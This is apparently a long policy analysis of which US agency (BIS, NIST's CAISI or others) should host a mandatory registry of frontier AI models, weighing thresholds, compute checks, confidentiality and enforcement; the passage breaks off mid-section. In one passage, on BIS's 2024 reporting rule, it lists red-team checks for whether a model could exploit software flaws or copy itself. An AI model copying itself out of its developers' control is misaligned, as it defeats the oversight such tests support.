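# Which US Agency Should Hold a Mandatory Registry of Frontier AI Models

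## What would a registry hold, and what must its host agency be able to do?

Under a mandatory registry, developers of frontier AI models must file with the government, which keeps a record of the models or of the companies that build them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and most US bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The US government already keeps many such registries, including those for securities brokers, medical device makers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

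As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to require AI developers to register their models. A 2023 executive order required them to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order sets up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, according to the Hoover Institution, rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would set transparency and audit requirements for the largest developers.

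### Registration, licensing and the unit of entry

Under registration, a company files information about a model and may then release it. Licensing also requires government approval, which officials can refuse. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) deliberately separates the two. It recommends keeping licences and compulsory safety standards out of the registry for now, because the tests on which officials would base a refusal are still immature.

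Registration comes closer to licensing when the agency can cancel an entry. If customers may use only registered models, removing a model from the register takes it off the market, which is much of what a licensing authority can do. The remaining difference is that under registration the developer can go ahead unless officials step in.

Registries also differ in whether they list models or the companies that develop them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies instead of models, and most of their argument also applies to registries. Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used less training compute (the total number of operations spent on training) than the usual threshold. Models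 like this gain much of their ability from computing done while they answer a question, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate a company when its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set level. They count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States.

A list of companies also has a weakness, since it identifies who is building models but gives officials little information about the models themselves. A hospital that wants to know whether a product is lawful needs to look up the product. A registry can cover both, and McKernon and colleagues collect company details along with model details. But the choice affects what expertise the host agency (the federal body that holds the registry) needs, since it takes accountants to review spending figures and engineers to review operation counts.

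### The scholarly proposals

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed the simplest version of a registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They objected that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Under their proposal, developers of any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The disclosure would be confidential, and the developer would keep the model itself. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model.

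On the host they wrote one sentence. "A secure office" inside an agency with related responsibilities could run the registry "initially", and they gave three examples, each with a reason:

- the Commerce Department, because it handles technology standards and export controls;
- the Energy Department, because it monitors AI safety and advises on technology safety in federal purchasing;
- the Department of Homeland Security, because it is responsible for critical infrastructure.

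They did not rank the three, but they suggested that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow a registry to start without new legislation. That would favour an agency that already administers such laws.

The 2024 design, by McKernon and colleagues, is far more detailed. It would require developers to register any model that uses at least 10^26 operations in training, is trained on at least 10^14 tokens (small units of text, such as words or letters), or has at least 10^12 active parameters (the adjustable numbers in use when the model runs). The compute threshold drops to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on material from high-risk fields, such as biological sequence data, or shown to lower the barrier to entry in such fields. McKernon and colleagues offer these numbers as an example, chosen to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. Developers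 would file before public release and revisit the entry twice a year.

| Field | What the developer would file |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration or tax number, legal structure, address, emergency contact |
| Model | Family and version names, release date, whether still on the market |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether users can get the weights (the trained parameters), data or source code |
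| Size | Total and average active parameters, the total accurate to within 10% |
| Training compute | All operations, including retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% of an independent assessment |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data; not its sources or copyright status at first |
| Architecture | A general description, too coarse for a rival to copy |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters, own premises or cloud, name of the cloud provider |
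| Security | Measures protecting weights, training data and code |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of whatever tests the developer has run |
| Uses | Main purpose in plain language, and major alternative uses found during development |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what would trigger a response |

Only approved officials could see most of this. The public could search the registry only to check whether a given model is on it. Customers would need that search because McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on them for enforcement. A business that uses a frontier model would have to verify that the model is registered or pay a fine, much as US employers must check that a new hire may work in the country. Fines on developers, set as a share of annual turnover, would be the secondary means of enforcement.

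They say the registry should sit "within a governmental agency" at national level, with as little outsourcing as possible, but they don't name the agency. They argue that outsourced oversight has gone wrong before, citing credit ratings before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft, and that a government that runs its own registry will learn about AI.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, returns to the scheme but, unlike most legislators, explains the threshold as the point where the government's knowledge ends, which may or may not be where danger begins. Her list of disclosures is close to the earlier ones, though she includes the sources of training data, which the 2024 design initially leaves out. She also expands on the power to cancel a registration. If customers must verify a registration continuously, perhaps at every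 call to the model, suspending it works as an "off-switch" and can halt deployment quickly.

She also doesn't name an agency, but she says the registry should be the "seed crystal" for any later regulator that the evidence turns out to justify. This seems to make the choice of agency more important. Almost any agency could probably host a filing office, but if the office is to grow into a regulator, the agency that first hosts it will shape what it becomes.

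Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of a law review article that Cuéllar co-wrote, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take months or years to set up. It adds that many of the same concerns apply to registration. The registry's advocates call it lightweight, and it may be for developers, but the agency would have more to do.

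### Five duties

None of these authors gives a job description for the host, but the design implies one. It comes to five duties.

1. Decide who files. Somebody has to set the threshold and keep moving it. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months, so a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take between a sixth and an eighth of that in two years. A typical task would be to work out the new figure and defend it to the companies it brings in.
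2. Receive and protect filings. Suppose a developer submits test results on how far its model helps someone make a pathogen. The agency has to keep them away from rivals and foreign intelligence services. Governments do fail at this: McKernon and colleagues recall the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, in which a group based in China reached 22.1 million records.
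3. Check the filings. The obvious case is a claimed figure for training compute, which gets a worked example below.
4. Compel and punish. When a company releases a large model and files nothing, the agency has to order it to hand over its records and then fine it. Lawyers call such orders and subpoenas compulsory process. The agency would need similar powers over customers who never checked.
5. Pass information to those who need it. Hadfield imagines one developer disclosing a dangerous capability for which the others have not yet tested. The agency would have to warn the people who can act on it without giving away the first company's trade secrets.

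For the compute check, take a developer that has not registered a model. Asked why, it reports 800 billion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of training data. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is just under the threshold. But McKernon and colleagues would allow an error of 10% in the parameter count and 5% in the token count, and if both figures are too low by that much, the true total is about 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The rule of thumb also covers only the main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from industry observers that later training stages take 10 to 20% of the total, and even 10% would put this model over the threshold.

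An official could not settle a close case by calculating from the figures on the form. The official would also have to see which chips ran, for how long and how hard. The 2024 list of fields includes the speed of the clusters but not the length of the run. McKernon and colleagues want the figure to match "an independent assessment" but do not say who would make it.

The official would also need rules for counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, among other things, whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data, whether a stretch of training repeated after a crash counts twice, and whether to count an experimental technique that used a great deal of compute and improved nothing. They accept that each question can be answered, but they worry that there are many possible answers, that companies will favour whichever keeps them below the threshold, and that regulators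 will then spend their time auditing training practices with no matching gain in safety. This objection is serious for a model near the threshold, but much weaker for a model at ten times the threshold, which no plausible counting rule would bring below it.

### Why the host matters in law

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so it cannot fine developers or demand their training logs without statutory authority. Congress could give those powers to any agency, so a candidate that lacks them today could still host the registry. But choosing that agency would require a longer statute, with more provisions to get through Congress.

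The registry would also inherit its host's rules and habits. The agency's existing rules on who may see, share and release confidential business information would govern the new filings unless Congress wrote special ones. Staff who have handled classified material for decades are likely to treat a sensitive test report differently from staff whose normal work is to publish. Expertise is also hard to legislate, since a statute can authorise a team of AI engineers but the agency still has to recruit them.

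Choosing a host agency may also mean choosing the legislators who write its powers and later question its director. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it by subject. The bills sent to the House Science Committee cleared it that summer. The safety provisions went to Energy and Commerce, which writes communications and consumer protection law, and had not had a hearing by mid-September. The subject of each bill determined which committee received it, and the host agency is arguably part of the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against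 a select panel on AI to defend their territory.

### The senators' list of candidates

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a framework for AI oversight to the colleagues leading the Senate's work on the subject. The original, which Senator Jack Reed's office (2024) published, covers four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The senators wrote that Congress "could give these oversight authorities" to an interagency body, an existing agency or a new one, and set out four options:

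- An interagency coordinating body, possibly modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It would draw on specialists from across the government.
- The Commerce Department, working through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards and does not regulate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The senators did not say which of them would do what.
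- The Energy Department, for its high-performance computing, its oversight of the national laboratories and its long experience with restricted and classified information.
- A new agency, because the risks "do not fit neatly" within the jurisdiction of any existing one.

They wanted whichever agency Congress picked to combine AI scientists and engineers with weapons and security experts, some on loan from other agencies.

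The senators' framework would do more than create a registry. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big customers. Developers would notify the overseer before training began, whereas McKernon and colleagues would require notice just before public release. Developers would also need a licence to release the model. An agency too weak to run that programme could still run a registry. But notice before training would put a company's unreleased plans in the government's files, so the framework would require stronger protection of secrets.

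The bill that grew out of the framework settled on one option. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The senators' options did not include Homeland Security, one of the three examples from 2023. Neither list includes the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

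## Could the Bureau of Industry and Security hold it?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive American technology may go abroad and to whom, and its agents investigate people who ship it without permission. BIS also surveys American industry for the military. In 2024 it used its survey powers to collect reports on frontier models, which is the closest any federal agency has come to running a mandatory registry.

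### The reporting duty of 2023 and 2024

The reporting duty began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. BIS later proposed a rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). Under the order, companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, would report on their training, security and safety tests. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone with a very large computing cluster would also report its location and computing power.

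A President cannot create new powers by executive order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct and survey industry for national defence. Its information clause allows him to demand reports by regulation or subpoena, require people to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, wherever he thinks this necessary to administer the Act. The clause expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. By 2024 BIS was routinely using it to survey industries for the Defense Department, Homeland Security and NASA.

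BIS started with a single survey. On 26 January 2024 it sent mandatory questions to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have turned the survey into a standing duty. A company would have to report if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
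- acquire, develop or come to possess a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. At 40% of that speed, it would take about a month. BIS would therefore have learned of any cluster that could train a frontier model in a matter of weeks, even if its owner had no model to report.

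The duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres counted as companies. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations.

Reporting would have followed a quarterly cycle:

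1. On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, the company would email BIS a notice of its qualifying activities, including those planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days.
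4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop.

The questions had to cover training activities and the measures protecting them from attack; who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them; the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave; and anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. From the red-team tests, BIS wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

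BIS's proposal would in effect have created a registry of developers, though a more limited one than McKernon and colleagues designed. The public could not have searched it, and customers would not have had to check it. But BIS would have learned about models much sooner because, like the four senators, it wanted notice before training began.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and expected the number to grow unless it raised them. It estimated the total burden on respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter, which is little work for companies that can afford such training runs.

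### What became of the rule and the Act

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which required the reports, on 20 January 2025. A proposed rule is not binding until the agency issues a final version, and BIS does not appear to have issued one. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference now that the order has been revoked.

Two other BIS rules are easy to confuse with the 2024 reporting rule. The first is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, just before Biden left office. It restricted exports of advanced chips and added a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told his officials not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. The law firm Pillsbury concludes from a later decision by the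 Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the rule is still legally in effect. The second is a planned chip export rule that the administration withdrew in March 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters.

The Defense Production Act is still in force, but only through short extensions. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026 and later extended it to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of this autumn's stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production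 among the authorities that the signed law extended.

A registry built on the Act would depend on these renewals. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and the power to collect information is not one of them. Under the 2024 schedule, a quarterly notice would have been due on 15 October 2025, but BIS would have had no power to demand it because the Act had lapsed. The previous lapse, in 1990 and 1991, lasted about ten months.

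Congress may soon extend the Act. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it to September 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service found no Senate companion as of mid-August. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expects either a broad year-end package or another temporary extension for the programmes that expire on 11 December.

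### Can a defence survey support a civilian register?

Even with the Act in force, critics can object that it was the wrong law to use. Congress gave the President the power to survey industry to find out whether it can support national defence, but a registry of frontier models would mainly serve public safety and would have no end date. If the survey power covers such a registry, a President could probably make any industry that interests the military report to him indefinitely.

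In its proposed rule, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. It concluded that the government must know who can build these models, and whether the models are reliable enough for military use and secure enough to resist sabotage. BIS added that adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, so the government needs to see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities to decide whether the defence industry requires new investment in response.

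Most of this argument is convincing. The military does buy products that contain AI, and a buyer has good reason to ask who makes a component and whether it works. The last step is the weakest, because a test of whether a chatbot helps an amateur grow a pathogen provides little information about the supply of military equipment. Officials seem more likely to have wanted the result because the pathogen is dangerous.

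The wording of the Act, however, helps BIS. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Levin's (2025) testimony to a House Financial Services subcommittee lists the broadening of that definition among the changes Congress has made to the Act. The information clause mentions reports and record-keeping and does not limit them to one-off surveys, so a permanent duty to report is less of a problem than the purpose of that duty. No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. A future court might be less favourable to BIS than the agency hoped, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

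A new statute would fix the defect. Congress could say that the registry exists to protect the public, name BIS as its host, and give BIS the powers it needs. The registry would no longer depend on the Defense Production Act or its expiry date.

But a new statute would also remove much of the case for BIS, which was attractive mainly because it could begin under existing law. Hadfield and colleagues saw that as a possible shortcut in 2023. If Congress has to write a statute anyway, BIS has to be compared with the other candidates on its staff, knowledge and habits. Choosing BIS would also involve House Financial Services, which handles the Defense Production Act, and House Foreign Affairs, which handles export controls. Neither committee received the main AI bills of summer 2026.

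### How BIS would perform the five duties

BIS has long experience deciding who must file, since many of its chip controls depend on technical measures of performance. The 2024 rule shows some of this skill in counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Its definition of a "training run" covers both the main training and later fine-tuning, but the rule leaves open the bigger question of whether a developer must add the two together. The imaginary developer in the previous section, whose main run fell just short of the threshold, would have to file only if the two are added.

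BIS could have fixed that in a final rule. A greater worry is whether it could keep a threshold up to date, since it recently left one AI rule unenforced and withdrew another before publication. Its staff may not be to blame. A former official told Freifeld that the March 2026 withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration.

BIS does best on protecting the information it receives. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing or disclosing survey answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm national defence, and violators face fines of up to $10,000. BIS also has recent experience with such surveys. In November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a 3D-printing survey of about 500 manufacturers, according to an official release carried by Newsroom America. Protecting information about frontier models would still be a challenge.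 In 2024 BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it, which suggests that it had not settled on a secure system.

BIS would be much better at checking a filing's claims about hardware than its claims about models. BIS licenses exports of advanced chips and investigates their diversion, so its staff know what the chips can do and who buys them. That knowledge would help them test a claim about training compute. The cluster reports would have added the location and speed of the largest installations. If the figures were still inconsistent, the Act would have let officials inspect the company's records and premises.

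BIS has little experience of judging what a model can do. Under the 2024 rule it would have collected the developers' own red-team results, and the rule did not provide for BIS to repeat the tests. Its recent requests for technical staff were for other work. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it asked for $6 million and 19 positions to add engineers who specialise in controlling sensitive technologies. The following year it asked for 38 engineers to rule on export licences and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. To test models, BIS would have to hire another kind of specialist or rely on CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, which is also in the Commerce Department.

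BIS has criminal investigators, which helps it compel companies to file, but the fines in the Defense Production Act are low. A company that ignores a demand for information faces a maximum fine of $10,000, which H.R. 7688 would raise to $100,000. A wilful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison. McKernon and colleagues wanted to fine developers a share of their annual turnover. For a company with $1 billion in sales, even 1% would be $10 million, a thousand times the present maximum. BIS can impose far heavier penalties for export violations, but failing to register a model in the United States is not one. The Act also doesn't let BIS fine a business for using an unregistered model. Congress would have to write new penalties for both.

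The duty to pass information on looks harder for BIS. The Defense, Energy and State Departments help it review export licences. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls report says*, the GAO urged BIS in 2025 to give these agencies all the relevant information and to consult them before changing a licence's conditions. The Commerce Department accepted the recommendations. Still, if BIS has trouble keeping its partners informed about decisions they share, it may also be slow to warn rival companies about a danger that one developer has disclosed. The confidentiality rule for filings would make such warnings harder, because one that revealed a company's survey answers would need a determination by the President. A registry statute would need an exception for urgent safety warnings.

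### Could BIS take on more work?

BIS has grown, but mostly in places that would not help a registry. The GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that, of the added positions, the GAO counted 76 in the enforcement arm, which reached 247, and one in Export Administration, the licensing arm, which reached 218. The head of Export Administration signed the 2024 reporting rule, so a registry would probably have gone to that arm.

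The administration wants a much larger bureau, but Congress has so far paid for only part of it.

| Fiscal year | BIS asked for | BIS received |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million, 830 positions | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million, 1,077 positions | Stopgap funding until 11 December 2026 |

BIS requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, over 90% more than the $235 million that Congress provided for 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). Nearly all the detail concerns export enforcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked for 290 more agents and 23 support specialists at a cost of nearly $152 million, and argued that the agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). If Congress approves the request, BIS will have many more people who can investigate smuggling, but few of them are likely to know how to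 interpret a model evaluation.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) concluded that BIS had done too little to make exporters obey its rules on China and Hong Kong. The audit examined whether BIS checked shipped goods on time and took the required steps against suspected violators. An agency hosting the registry would similarly have to verify what companies report and act when they break the rules.

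The auditors announced their review in July 2024, so some of these failings may predate the current leadership. That would fit Kessler's (2026) testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, in which he called earlier penalties "anemic" and said enforcement had become stronger under Trump. Newsday reported that a Senate inquiry in December 2024 also found that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its chip controls and relied too heavily on chip makers to comply voluntarily. But according to Torres Trade Law, Kessler says his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle, so the shortage appears to have continued under the new administration.

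Licensing has problems too. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in Transport Topics, reported staff turnover of nearly 20%, a fall of about 25% in licences processed and billions of dollars in delayed exports. The GAO says BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

The registry itself, however, would be small. If fifteen companies each filed four times a year, BIS would receive 60 notices a year, and it already surveys hundreds of manufacturers at once. Even a dedicated team of 30 would add only about 5% to its 2024 headcount. BIS could probably receive and store the filings with modest new funding.

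Checking the filings would take chip engineers and investigators whom BIS already needs elsewhere. A manager facing a backlog of chip licences and a White House that wants the chips sold would have a strong reason to borrow engineers from the registry, since nobody is waiting for its filings. To prevent this, Congress would have to give the registry its own budget and staff. That would create something close to a separate office inside BIS, which would still have to get its model testing from somewhere else.

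## Could NIST hold it?

The model testers BIS would need already work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of the Commerce Department. Congress founded NIST in 1901 to maintain the country's standards of measurement. Its scientists develop reliable ways to measure things as different as the frequency of an atomic clock and the strength of an encryption method. NIST is an obvious candidate to hold a registry of frontier models because the registry would contain many measurements.

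NIST writes standards and usually leaves enforcement to others. For example, it publishes a handbook of requirements for commercial weighing equipment. States adopt the handbook as law, and state or county inspectors test shops' scales and penalise those that cheat. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

Under its governing statute, NIST develops measurement methods, does research and helps industry, but it has no general power to demand a company's records or fine anyone. If Congress required developers to register without providing for enforcement, NIST could only ask a developer that hadn't registered to file.

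### CAISI's work and resources

NIST's AI testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, the centre's new remit was to help industry develop voluntary standards and to make voluntary agreements with AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's web page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it still describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing.

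CAISI's greatest asset is its agreements with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let CAISI test models before and after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms at the American frontier, so with these five developers CAISI already has voluntary access to at least half of the companies a registry would cover. Trump's June 2026 order relies on the same kind of voluntary sharing.

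CAISI has very little money for this work. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The report also mentions departures from CAISI, but not how many people have left or remain.

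CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lasted only days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. Fall's exit may be less alarming than it looked, because *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in early November.

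Burns's removal is the bigger worry for a registry. Most people who have worked on a frontier training run did so at a company that would have to file. If a past job at Anthropic rules out a candidate, NIST will struggle to hire people who know what to look for in a filing.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more money. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but if they are right, a registry statute would have to specify whether White House staff may read the filings.

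### What NIST could check

NIST would be best at checking what companies file. Someone has to settle the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about how to count training compute. Choosing a counting rule and getting different laboratories to apply it consistently would be ordinary work for NIST.

CAISI could also test developers' claims about what their models can do, which the 2024 BIS rule did not provide for. If a developer told NIST that its model gave no useful help with growing a pathogen, CAISI could write its own questions for the model and check the answers against that claim.

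But nobody can yet test certain claims well. Many new models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a huge mistake along the way. The AP also reported that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. NIST is a sensible place to develop one, but until it does, officials could only record what developers say about their agents.

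NIST has a more basic gap in checking training hardware. Running a finished model doesn't show how many chips trained it, or for how long, so CAISI's tests could not settle the close case of a developer reporting 9.6 × 10^25 operations. NIST would need people who can read data centre logs and the legal right to see them. BIS is ahead of NIST on both.

NIST's record on keeping secrets is mixed. CAISI has handled unreleased models since 2024, which is useful practice for sensitive filings. But NIST is largely a publishing organisation, and it would have to deny most of its staff access to a registry. The Associated Press says CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST lists a recent CAISI guidance document on preparing for incidents during training and testing,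 so the halt seems to apply more to test results than to general advice.

### Would new powers drive the companies away?

CAISI tests American models before release because developers let it. A company that shares an unreleased model exposes the model's weaknesses, and it is willing to do so partly because CAISI cannot punish it for what the tests find. If NIST could impose fines, company lawyers would probably want to review every message to the testers. NIST would then receive little beyond what the statute required, and it would lose the early access and informal explanations from engineers that help its staff develop better tests.

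This is the main objection to NIST as host, and it is stronger for some kinds of information than others. A statute can compel a company to report its parameter count or the size of its computing cluster, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to tell NIST that a test is badly designed. NIST could therefore run the registry well and still become worse at measurement if engineers stopped offering such criticism.

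NIST's power to compel evidence about building failures is some evidence on whether it could hold a mandatory registry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, engineers studying the World Trade Center collapse had trouble getting the building plans, and much of the steel went to scrap before they could examine it. Congress responded by passing the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002. When a building fails and many people die or could have died, the Act lets NIST enter the site, inspect records, and subpoena witnesses and evidence. If someone ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a court to enforce it.

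Congress attached limits to these powers. Nobody may use the resulting report as evidence in a suit for damages, and NIST cannot make anyone adopt a building code. NIST must also keep volunteered safety information private if it does not bear directly on the failure and the director finds that disclosure would discourage others from coming forward. Congress evidently saw the same danger that worries people about CAISI, and tried to protect voluntary cooperation in the same law that created the subpoena power.

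It seems to have worked. NIST kept its relationships with engineers and with the private bodies that write model building codes, and those bodies adopted changes based on its World Trade Center recommendations. But the comparison is limited, because NIST cannot fine the owner of a collapsed building, so its experience covers only the power to demand facts and not the power to punish. Such an owner also usually deals with NIST once, after a disaster, while a frontier developer would deal with it several times a year. NIST also has little practice, since its 2021 investigation of the Champlain Towers South collapse in Florida was only its fifth under the Act.

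NIST may also be reluctant to use its powers. James Quintiere, a fire scientist formerly at NIST, told the House Science Committee in 2005 that the institute had not used its full authority to seek facts about the World Trade Center. He was one critic of a very large investigation, but a registry host would routinely have to demand information from companies it would like to keep as partners.

Encryption may be a closer comparison. NIST and a Canadian partner keep a public list of encryption modules (the hardware or software that scrambles data) that have passed tests at accredited laboratories. Federal agencies may use only listed modules to protect sensitive information. NIST can revoke a listing, yet vendors still help it write encryption standards. The list works much like the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, since both rely on customers to check them. The main difference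 is that vendors apply because they want federal sales, so NIST never has to pursue a company that stays away.

Frontier developers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with CAISI. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. NIST could probably receive compulsory filings, and even demand missing ones, without losing its partners, provided that another body brought enforcement cases. Letting NIST impose fines itself would be much riskier.

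### Three legislative designs

Three proposals from 2026 would give NIST or CAISI different parts of the work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would make CAISI an overseer. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a version of Obernolte's bill, would establish CAISI in law as a voluntary testing body. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October that would have NIST write safety standards, MeriTalk reported.

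| Proposal | Filings | Standards and rules | Testing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI holds incident, risk and audit reports | Commerce Secretary writes transparency rules; CAISI writes audit rules and voluntary standards | CAISI evaluates models; private auditors that it licenses examine developers | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
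| H.R. 9363 | None required; the centre holds what companies volunteer | NIST, voluntary only | The centre, under voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| Cantwell framework | MeriTalk's account names no holder | NIST | Government and independent experts, plus independent auditors | MeriTalk's account names no enforcer |

#### The Great American AI Act draft

The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total. It would therefore cover the imaginary developer at 9.6 × 10^25 operations once later training added about 5%, if the company and its affiliates took in more than $50 million a year.

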